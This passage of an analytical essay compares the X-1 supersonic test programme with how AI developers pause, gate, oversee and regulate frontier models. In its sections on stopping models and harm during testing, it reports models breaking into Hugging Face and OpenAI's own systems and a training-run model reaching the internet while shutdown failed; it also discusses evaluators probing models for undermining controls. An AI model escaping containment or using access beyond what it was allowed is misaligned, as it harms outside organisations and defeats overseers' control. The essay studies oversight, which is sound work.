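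Anthropic argued in August 2026 that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and made its argument conditional on the safeguards continuing to hold. Pausing delays development, and a developer with strong enough safeguards may gain little from it. However, an engineer could compare a measured load on the X-1 with 18 g, whereas Anthropic has no single figure for how much more capable a model could become before its safeguards failed. Because that margin is so hard to measure, having a tested way to stop as well would be safer.

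### Stopping a model

OpenAI turned back several times in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, it paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August pause in reinforcement learning the first time OpenAI had paused any development work over safety. The company had already suspended its own staff's access to a long-running model that summer, so the claim is true only if the staff's access counts as use rather than development.

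During the August pause, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold and trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its own safeguards. Like Yeager's return to lower speeds, this let the company keep learning without going straight back to the level that had caused concern.

The next retreat began on 20 September, when a model in training reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

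OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume only after testing the system further and confirming that it had closed the gap. The pause ended on 1 October.

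On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page. Nine days later, the company said it could now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, presumably using the same system. 日本時事新聞 reports that training also now stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. If detection again took 15 minutes, a model would run for almost 16 minutes, compared with about two and three-quarter hours in September. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would pass before the order to stop, so detecting problems sooner would help much more than making the halt faster.

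At full power, the X-1 used up its propellant in about two and a half minutes and then slowed down, even if the pilot did nothing. A training run can continue for weeks if nobody stops it, so developers need a reliable way to shut it down. They could test the shutdown on a harmless job before starting a risky one, as the X-1 team tested its jettison system.

After release, developers can turn back most easily if the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Withdrawing an established model can be harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August, users complained so strongly that OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. Suddenly withdrawing a model that a hospital or a security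 team depends on might cause harm.

### Harm that a developer cannot undo

Once other people have copied a model's weights, they can run the model on their own computers and train it further, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch it off. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved, intending a limited release that it could widen later. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights publicly. A developer could also lose control of an unreleased model if its weights were stolen, which helps to explain why METR found measures to protect weights in 11 developers' safety policies.

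A developer also cannot take back what people have learned from a model. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents new answers, but users keep the ones they already have, such as working attack code or instructions for a weapon. Even the news that something is possible is hard to contain. The Air Force kept Yeager's supersonic flight secret, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported it about ten weeks later, on 22 December 1947. Many of the story's details were wrong, but anyone building a supersonic aircraft now knew it could be done.

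Some harm happens during testing, before a release gate has any effect. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that it had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face so that it could measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests.

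Models can be especially risky during development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Testers may also have removed other safeguards to elicit its capabilities. Although far fewer people can use the model during testing, it may have less protection then than after release, whereas the X-1 had its full structural strength on every test flight.

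This makes isolation especially important during testing, but isolation may not be enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew this lesson from the Hugging Face break-in and now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

### Where the strictest gate belongs

How much a developer can undo depends on where the model is and what it has already done.

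| Stage | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training in isolation | Stop the run, return to an earlier saved version or delete the model | Theft of the weights, or damage if the model gets out |
| Internal use | Remove staff access and disconnect the model from tools | Damage to the company's systems or to outsiders, and leaks |
| Hosted release | Restrict or withdraw the model for everyone | Harm already done and answers users have kept |
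| Open-weight release | Publish a warning or a safer version | Copies of the weights and whatever people do with them |

Open-weight release is the hardest kind to undo. Suppose a model has a hidden danger that causes the same amount of harm each day whether the model is hosted or open. The developer withdraws the hosted version after three days, but people use the open one for two years, so the open release causes about 240 times as much harm. If the developer would accept a 1% chance of such a danger in the hosted model, the chance in the open one would have to be 240 times lower, or about 0.004%, for the expected harm to be equal.

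No current test could justify such a precise figure, and the real difference could be larger or smaller. A hosted model may reach more people each day, while users of an open one can remove its safeguards. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study the model and find problems its developer missed. If equally capable weights are already public, one more release may add little danger. But when a model would give attackers a new ability, the fact that published weights cannot be withdrawn is a strong reason to set a stricter gate for open-weight release than for hosted release.

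A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access, which limits harm that builds up with use, such as mass-produced fraud. Withdrawal does much less against a danger that needs only one successful answer, such as the missing step in making a biological weapon. The developer may learn of that kind of problem only when withdrawal is too late, so it needs strong safeguards before the first customer gets access.

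A gate at release is also too late for a model that could cause serious harm without a malicious user. The strictest gate should come before the developer first gives such a model tools or any possible route to outside systems, even if that happens during training. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development at the Critical level follows this reasoning.

At such an early gate, nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so developers have to design isolation and monitoring for a more capable model than they expect. The X-1's sponsors similarly specified more strength than anyone could show the aircraft would need. Developers also need to test the shutdown before the run starts.

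Developers who plan to release a model's weights could host the model first and release the weights months later if no serious problem appeared. They would learn from real use while they could still withdraw the model. Hosting would not reveal what people could do after retraining the model or removing its safeguards, so the developers would have to try both themselves before releasing the weights.

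## Who decides whether to take the next step

Staged evaluation of an AI model does little good if everyone who can approve the next step wants to take it. On the X-1, Yeager shared that decision with two engineers, took advice from the NACA and had limits set by a colonel, although popular accounts describe him as relying on his own judgement. He also faced most of the danger himself, which is rarely true of the people who decide whether to train or release an AI model.

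### The X-1's chain of decision

Before each flight, the NACA's engineers recommended a Mach number. Yeager, Ridley and Richard Frost, the Bell engineer on loan to the Army, then decided whether to accept it. Young describes these three as making all the final decisions about pace and objectives. But in his epilogue he says Yeager and Ridley alone made the final decisions, after consulting Frost, Williams and Major Robert Cardenas, who flew the B-29 and ran the Army's unit at the test site. The NACA could not veto a flight in either account.

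Yeager had no college education and admitted that he often could not follow the NACA's planning meetings. Ridley, who had a master's degree in aeronautical engineering, took him aside and explained them. Yeager said that Ridley was the only person who could have kept him from flying the X-1. The arrangement therefore depended on Ridley's judgement about as much as on Yeager's.

Colonel Boyd, at Wright Field in Ohio, chose the crew and set the outer limits. By Yeager's own account, after he lost elevator control, Boyd approved the ground tests of the stabilizer but kept the decision to fly again for himself. Boyd also told Yeager privately that he would respect a refusal. Above Boyd, General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the Army Air Forces, had spent more than three weeks deciding whether the Army should run the fast programme. But there was no formal safety review of each flight, and the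 team at the test site never had more than 25 people.

The NACA's influence came from its data analysis, which the Army's team needed to judge the previous flight properly. The NACA's engineers had nearly all the information but no power to stop a flight.

### How the limits held

Boyd visited the team in August 1947 and warned them not to get too eager. Yeager and Ridley assured him that the first powered flight would not exceed Mach 0.82, within the range Bell had already flown. On 29 August, with senior officers watching, Yeager did an unplanned slow roll, and the engine quit when the pressure in the oxygen tank fell. He restarted it, dived towards the runway, lit all four chambers and climbed away, reaching Mach 0.85.

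The excess was only Mach 0.03, the size of one of Williams's planned increments. But it took Yeager past Bell's top speed on a flight that gave the engineers little useful data. Boyd demanded that Yeager explain in writing why he had disobeyed a direct order. Yeager, with Ridley's help, blamed "the excited condition of the undersigned". Boyd had grounded pilots for much less, and he had a backup pilot, Robert Hoover, but he kept Yeager on.

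The reprimand may have worked. On the next flight, Yeager shut down a rocket chamber as soon as the gauge reached the planned figure.

The limit for 14 October was different because in practice it depended on Yeager's own confidence. The NACA had warned him about an indicated Mach 0.96 but left him free to go faster if he was certain it was safe, so his flight to a true Mach 1.06 was not disobedience. He had some grounds for going on, since both the stabilizer and the elevator had responded and he felt no violent buffeting. But he couldn't be certain about a speed that no one had flown, and nobody on the ground could check how certain he was.

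The flight surgeon, the one person whose job was to judge whether the pilot was fit, could probably also have stopped that flight. Yeager had broken two ribs in a riding accident over the weekend and feared that the surgeon would ground him, so he went to a civilian doctor off the base. He told only Ridley, who helped him lock the cockpit door with a ten-inch piece of broomstick. The two men with the final say on the flight had therefore kept the injury from the surgeon.

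### The pilot's personal stake

The case for this arrangement is that the same man mostly had the knowledge and control and faced the danger. Yeager had studied the aircraft closely enough to impress Frost, could shut down the engine within seconds, and would probably die if he was badly wrong. He had also accepted the risk knowingly, since Boyd chose from volunteers and told every pilot he interviewed that the project was dangerous. The B-29's crew and the chase pilots were also at risk, but they belonged to the same small team, and the bomber's pilot helped with the planning.

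The programme nearly used a contract pilot for its most hazardous flights. The NACA wanted to control the research but did not want its own pilots to make those flights. On 14 October 1946, exactly a year before Yeager's supersonic flight, Army and NACA officials agreed that hiring a pilot under contract was the fairest course. Bell had already reached a handshake agreement to pay Goodlin $150,000 over five years, but neither the Army nor the NACA had the money. This was part of the reason that those who controlled the programme also took on its danger.

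It is less clear that the danger made Yeager careful. In August he broke the limit that Boyd had set from the ground, perhaps because a pilot who volunteers for such flights is likely to accept more risk than most people. A personal stake also gives the pilot a reason to want good information but doesn't provide it. Virden and de Havilland had as much to lose as Yeager did, and both died in high-speed flights.

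The team had other reasons to hurry. It had orders to pass Mach 1 as soon as possible, and Boyd wanted to show that military pilots could do research flying, which an act of Congress had largely closed to them in 1926. Relations with the NACA were also poor. Yeager thought Williams had a reputation for being pompous, and Williams, according to Young, did not treat the Army's men as fellow professionals. A team that resents its advisers may discount good advice. Yeager complained that the NACA's recommended speeds would have kept him from the sound barrier for six months, but a longer programme might not have been worse.

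The rivalry also gave the team a reason to avoid a crash. Boyd believed an accident could set the supersonic programme back by a couple of years, and failure would have confirmed the doubts of people who thought military pilots too inexperienced. It is hard to tell from nine flights which motive was stronger. If each flight had carried a 10% chance of killing the pilot, Yeager would still have had about a 39% chance of surviving all nine. We therefore cannot conclude from the outcome that the team judged the risks well.

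### Who holds authority at AI developers

OpenAI's formal arrangement looks similar. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The advisory group's role is roughly the NACA's, and the committee's is something like Boyd's.

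The committee gained more formal power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, without pushback, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models.

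The same group doubts that the committee can do this job well. Its members are part-time, and it has no publicly known staff of its own. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two new directors ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give more people a financial interest in releases.

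The events before the Hugging Face break-in suggest a more basic difficulty, which is that the committee may not learn of a danger in time to use its power to halt. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Staff close to the work made these decisions, and it is not publicly known whether the committee heard of the earlier failures. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had told the committee about the breaches.

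Other developers also leave the decision inside the company. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final judgement on capability thresholds to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic has the power to choose a majority of the board, but it does not vote on each model. Google's 2025 framework had internal councils approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level.

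Most of the people who make these decisions gain from a successful release, through their shares, pay or standing in a competitive field. They would also suffer in a worldwide catastrophe, but much of the harm from a smaller failure, such as a cyberattack or a wave of fraud, would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

### What outside evaluators may see

For years, outside evaluators had less access and authority than people sometimes assumed. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its work on them as informal pilots. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, as saying that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

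Independent evaluators' access widened in 2026. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November.

METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample monitoring records and saved versions of the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*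 describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is much more access than evaluators had before, but less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and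 that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The rules on publication matter as much as the rules on access. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how these limits affected its work, so readers would know that something was missing, even if they could not judge the missing material. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that OpenAI published in September, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Assessors may therefore also have to wait to publish.

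The assessors can advise and publish, but OpenAI decides whether to continue training or release a model. The NACA had no veto either, but it received all the flight data and could talk to the pilot at any time. An evaluator with the same authority but much less information is in a weaker position than Williams was.

Government institutes also depend largely on cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under voluntary agreements, but have no general legal power to block a release. Governments can still apply informal pressure, as the US government did when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Individual legislators have less influence. When Representative Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents, the company replied but did not provide them.

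### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with limited access depends on employees to explain what it sees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the company's own inquiry. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first press report to 1 October.

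Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her access to that email for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' joint letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

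OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

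Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter, and parts of both accounts could be true. A company might dismiss someone for sharing information with an evaluator against its rules and sincerely regard that as a matter of confidentiality, while the employee sincerely believes the evaluation required sharing it. The reasons may also differ among the three, since the one Wang reports has nothing to do with METR. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, but that does not help decide a case where the company denies that the concerns were the reason for the dismissal.

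The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was among the four assessors named less than six weeks after the letter. The November restrictions are closer to the narrower access the researchers feared, but they may have had other causes, such as security concerns after the summer's incidents.

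Whichever account is right, employees now have a reason to be cautious with evaluators. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may say less, and the evaluator will not know what was left out. Williams worked for a different agency from Boyd, so when he thought Yeager had been undisciplined, he could say so without giving Boyd power over his job.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving someone outside the company the power to stop a model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary EU Code of Practice also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a demand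 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company spending billions on training.

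OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI says the framework applies to its released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. Not For Private Gain points out that this legally relevant document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The promises most like the X-1's limits may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

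SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not expressly cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so it might not protect someone in the position Korbak describes.

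Congress has not passed a comparable law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, all three major proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
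| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer decides; the state can seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | A federal regulator, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | A federal regulator, whose approval a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal regulator, with government evaluators inside companies |

Not all of the companies oppose such rules. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capability, and it has supported California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

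### Who corresponds to the pilot

Evaluators are in a position closer to that of the NACA's engineers than to Yeager's. They often test a model before the public can use it, and they understand it better than most people. But they are unlikely to be the ones hurt if a test goes wrong, and they cannot end a training run as Yeager could shut down his engine.

The first users share some of the danger. A company that lets a new model work on its files may lose them, and it can disconnect the model if it sees a problem. Choosing informed volunteers, as Boyd did, would make an early release fairer. But early users usually know little about how the model works, and their consent covers only their own losses, even though a customer may use the model to attack someone else without suffering any harm itself.

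The public is exposed to the danger, as the pilot was, but has almost none of his other attributes. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, did not know it was happening, and could not call it off. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. When Yeager felt the elevator fail, he acted at once. In July 2026 the people in danger noticed the problem, but the people who could stop it were at OpenAI.

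No one in AI combines the pilot's knowledge, control and exposure to the danger. Liability could partly reconnect control with exposure by making developers pay for the harm their models do to others, as the draft SAFE AI Act would in some cases. It works less well for the largest dangers. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but carried a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm would be $50 billion. If the company could lose no more than $500 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be only $5 billion, so it could still expect to profit by going ahead.

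For dangers of that size, someone who does not profit from the release needs the power to stop it. Yeager's record suggests that such a person would have been useful even when the man making the decision was risking his own life. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has much of the formal power, but it would need its own staff, direct access to test results and members who do not also sit on the company's board. It would also need to be told about problems while a test was still running.

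## How far one successful programme can serve as a precedent

Put formally, the argument from the X-1 to AI runs as follows:

1. The X-1 team raised its speed in steps.
2. The steps are the reason it passed Mach 1 without losing the pilot or the aircraft.
3. Advancing AI through gates based on capability resembles the X-1 programme in the respects that made the steps work.
4. Gates of this kind should therefore work for AI.

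The first premise is true, although the two largest increases came last. The second and third are much harder to defend.

### How much the steps explain

The team knew more before it flew than the popular story suggests, which is one reason to doubt the second premise. Peebles, in *Confronting the "Sound Barrier"*, quotes Axel Mattson's May 1947 report on his wind-tunnel tests, issued five months before Yeager lost elevator control. Mattson concluded that at Mach 0.9 the pilot would need the stabilizer because of a "loss and reversal in elevator control", and that the stabilizer would work up to at least Mach 0.93, where his tests ended.

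Peebles therefore treats the corrected airspeed as the real surprise of 10 October, and the loss of elevator control as something the NACA had foreseen. That goes a little too far, because nobody had tested the stabilizer between Mach 0.93 and 1. But Mattson's tests, like the aircraft's design, deserve some credit for the success. The flights confirmed his prediction and extended it to higher speeds.

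If the steps were the main reason for success, other teams that used them should usually have succeeded too. But three research aircraft of the same period went out of control after their teams had raised speed in steps. The figures in the table come mainly from All-Aero's *de Havilland DH 108 Swallow* (2024), *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A*, and Day and Reisert's *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane* (1959).

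| Aircraft and date | Earlier top speeds | Speed on the accident flight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.H. 108, September 1946 | Mach 0.87 | About Mach 0.875 | Broke up; Geoffrey de Havilland died |
| X-1A, December 1953 | Mach 1.15, 1.5, 1.9 | Mach 2.44 | Tumbled about 50,000 feet; Yeager recovered |
| X-2, September 1956 | Mach 2.53, 2.87 | Mach 3.20 | Went out of control; Milburn Apt died |

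### The D.H. 108 and a combination nobody had tried

The D.H. 108 was a British jet with swept wings and no horizontal tail. Its pilot controlled both pitch and roll with elevons, which are hinged surfaces on the wings. De Havilland planned the high-speed dives in a sensible order, testing first a high airspeed (and so a high force of air on the structure), then a high Mach number, and then both together. It did not intend to go beyond Mach 0.87 until the aircraft had powered controls.

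On 26 September de Havilland flew level at 637 miles an hour at 9,000 feet, about Mach 0.86 in standard air. The next day he began a dive from about 10,000 feet to check the aircraft's handling for the record attempt, and it broke up. If the usual figure of Mach 0.875 for the dive is right, he was only about Mach 0.01 faster than the day before, a third of the increment in Williams's cautious plan for the X-1. That figure is uncertain, and *Nearly 700 Miles an Hour*, a newspaper report from that December, quotes experts who thought he had been flying much faster.

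Investigators first suspected a gust. One of only 15 miles an hour would have raised the Mach number from 0.87 to 0.89, where wind-tunnel tests showed that the aircraft was in serious danger. According to the manufacturer's report, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, the cause was a loss and then a reversal of elevon control, which could have tipped the nose down beyond recovery.

The test pilot John Derry found a better explanation in 1948, while preparing for a different record in another D.H. 108. When Mach number and airspeed were both high, the nose began to swing up and down faster than a pilot could correct. At about Mach 0.88 near sea level, the swings could grow in less than a second until they were large enough to break the wings.

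De Havilland's team had approached the danger in steps and kept the last one small. But the team was tracking two quantities that each seemed safe at the level reached, and the danger came from their combination. Even a smaller step might not have helped, since a pilot can't act on less than a second of warning.

### The X-1A and inertia coupling

The X-1A was a longer X-1 that carried more fuel. Yeager flew it, and he and the engineer Ridley planned the flights, as they had in 1947. This makes it an unusually close comparison with the X-1.

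On 20 November 1953 the NACA's Scott Crossfield became the first person to fly at twice the speed of sound, in a Navy aircraft. Yeager and Ridley were in a hurry to beat his record before the fiftieth anniversary of powered flight on 17 December, and called their plan "Operation NACA Weep". Yeager flew four times in three weeks, raising his top speed in growing steps of Mach 0.35, 0.40 and 0.54.

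After the third flight, Bell's engineers warned that the X-1A might become unstable above Mach 2.3. Yeager's report on that flight is dated 11 December, and the next day he flew to Mach 2.44. When he shut down the engine, the aircraft rocked from side to side and began to roll, and Yeager could not stop it with the controls. It tumbled for about 70 seconds, with forces of up to 8 g, and his helmet cracked the canopy. He recovered from a spin at 25,000 feet. "Those guys were so right!" he said over the radio. He added later that he would have used an ejection seat if the aircraft had had one.

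Boslaugh, in *Research Airplanes Without Rockets*, attributes the tumble to roll coupling, also called inertia coupling. Supersonic aircraft had short, thin wings and carried most of their mass in a long fuselage. When such an aircraft rolls with its nose pointing slightly away from the direction of flight, the heavy nose and tail tend to swing outward, like weights on a spinning rod. The fin and horizontal tail can push the aircraft back into line during a slow roll, but if the roll is fast enough, the outward swing is stronger and the aircraft pitches and yaws violently.

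Day (1997), in *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft*, gives the condition for this. Suppose that an aircraft disturbed in level flight swings its nose from side to side at a natural frequency *ω*, and that it then rolls at a rate *p*, both in radians per second. If nearly all its mass lies along the fuselage, its tendency to straighten out is roughly proportional to:

*ω*² − *p*²

This reaches zero when the roll rate equals the natural frequency. The same applies to pitching, and the lower of the two frequencies sets the limit. At high Mach numbers the fin becomes less effective, so *ω* falls. If the fin becomes half as effective, the roll rate the aircraft can tolerate drops by about 30%.

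Stepwise testing can miss inertia coupling because an aircraft can fly straight and steadily at each new speed while its tolerance for rolling shrinks, and the pilot may notice nothing until he rolls. William Phillips of the NACA worked out the theory in 1948, but few designers paid attention until aircraft started going out of control.

The NACA then tested the theory in flight. On 27 October 1954 its pilot Joseph Walker rolled the X-3, a long, slender jet, at Mach 0.92. The aircraft yawed and pitched up, and he lost control for several seconds. Stepwise testing is meant to provide early warnings like this one, but on the same flight Walker dived to Mach 1.05 and rolled again. This time the motions put loads of up to 7 g on the aircraft. The recordings closely matched the theory.

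At about the same time, the Air Force lost two F-100A fighters to inertia coupling during flight tests. NACA engineers tried three fins on an F-100A and found one that made the plane acceptably resistant to it.

### The X-2 and a correct forecast

The X-2 was a swept-wing rocket aircraft designed for Mach 3. Its team had a better way to predict the next flight than the X-1's team did. Richard Day, the NACA's project engineer, programmed a computer with measurements from each flight, extrapolated them to the next speed, and let the pilot practise flying at that speed on the computer. Day writes that this was the first simulator used both to plan test flights and to train pilots for them.

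The simulator needed data from short control movements that the pilots made in flight, but they made none above Mach 2.4. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Everest set an Air Force record of Mach 2.87 in July 1956, but his flight added no stability data at that speed. The Air Force therefore planned the next high-speed flight with measurements that ended at Mach 2.4.

Even so, the forecast was good. Day and Reisert report that between Mach 2.7 and 3.2, under the most pessimistic assumptions, the aircraft would be stable with its wing at about 2 degrees to the oncoming air and would go out of control above 4 degrees. An aircraft needs a larger angle to turn, so Day's team told the pilots to fly nearly straight until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. Everest slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning.

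Captain Milburn Apt made his first rocket flight on 27 September, days before the Air Force was due to hand the X-2 to the NACA. He flew the planned climb almost perfectly. The engine burned about 15 seconds longer than expected, which took him to Mach 3.2 and further from the lake bed where he had to land. His instructions required him to keep flying away from it, but he started to turn. According to ETHW's *At the High Speed Flight Station*, he had already begun when Day radioed, "Don't turn yet!"

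The wing's angle rose to 5 degrees. When Apt tried to stop the increasing bank with the ailerons, they pushed the nose sideways, and this sideways motion rolled the aircraft further into the bank. The roll rate passed the critical value of 1.35 radians per second, or a full roll in less than five seconds, and inertia coupling threw the X-2 into a spin. Apt separated the nose capsule but could not get out of it to use his parachute.

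Day does not know whether Apt distrusted the simulator, as most pilots did, or feared missing the lake. General Stanley Holtoner, who commanded the base, later said the accident would not have happened if Apt's superiors had told him to stop at a specific speed. Instead, they had given him a flight path that would produce as much speed as possible.

### Did these teams abandon the method?

The X-1A and X-2 accidents can be read as support for the engineering case for stepwise testing, because engineers identified the danger in advance both times and the teams went ahead anyway. This is less helpful to an AI developer, who has to rely on the method as people use it when they have competitors and deadlines. The X-1A's team had both, and the X-2's team had a handover date.

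The reply also makes it too easy to protect the second premise. In 1947 Yeager took his two largest steps last, and on the final flight he flew faster than the NACA had advised while hiding two broken ribs. If the X-1 had tumbled at Mach 1.06, people would probably now describe it as another case of a team abandoning careful testing. If a programme counts as properly stepwise only when it succeeds, neither accidents nor successes can be evidence about whether stepping works.

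A better defence would specify, before looking at the result, what the X-2 programme lacked. The later X-15 programme suggests one answer. Its team had forecasts like the X-2's but changed the aircraft in response, whereas the X-2's team relied on the pilot to avoid the danger. While planning the X-15's high-altitude flights, Day found on a simulator that the lower part of the tail would make the aircraft uncontrollable during the return if its automatic damping failed. The team removed that part, checked the change on a flight to only Mach 4.3, and later made it permanent. The three X-15s made 199 flights, and one pilot, Michael Adams, died in 1967.

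### What the NACA's slower programme adds

The NACA's own X-1 is the most natural comparison, since it was nearly the same aircraft at the same base. According to NASA, the NACA accepted it on 25 September 1947. If Hoover passed Mach 1 on 4 March 1948, the NACA took 161 days from acceptance to do so, compared with the Army's 96 days from the official start of its programme.

Both programmes passed Mach 1 without a serious accident, so comparing them gives no evidence that the slower one was safer. With only one aircraft in each programme, the comparison could hardly have provided any. The programmes also shared data and Hoover flew second, so their results were not independent.

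The NACA did learn more per minute of flight. Its aircraft carried instruments for stability, control and structural loads from the start, while the Air Force's began with very few. But such data take time to collect, however fast a programme moves. By May 1948 the two aircraft had spent a combined total of about 16 minutes above Mach 1, 13 in the Air Force's and three in the NACA's. Williams explained that above Mach 0.9 a pilot had time for one planned manoeuvre per flight, and anything else was luck. Each aircraft also burned off about 5,000 of its 12,000 pounds during a flight, which shifted its balance and made measurements hard to compare.

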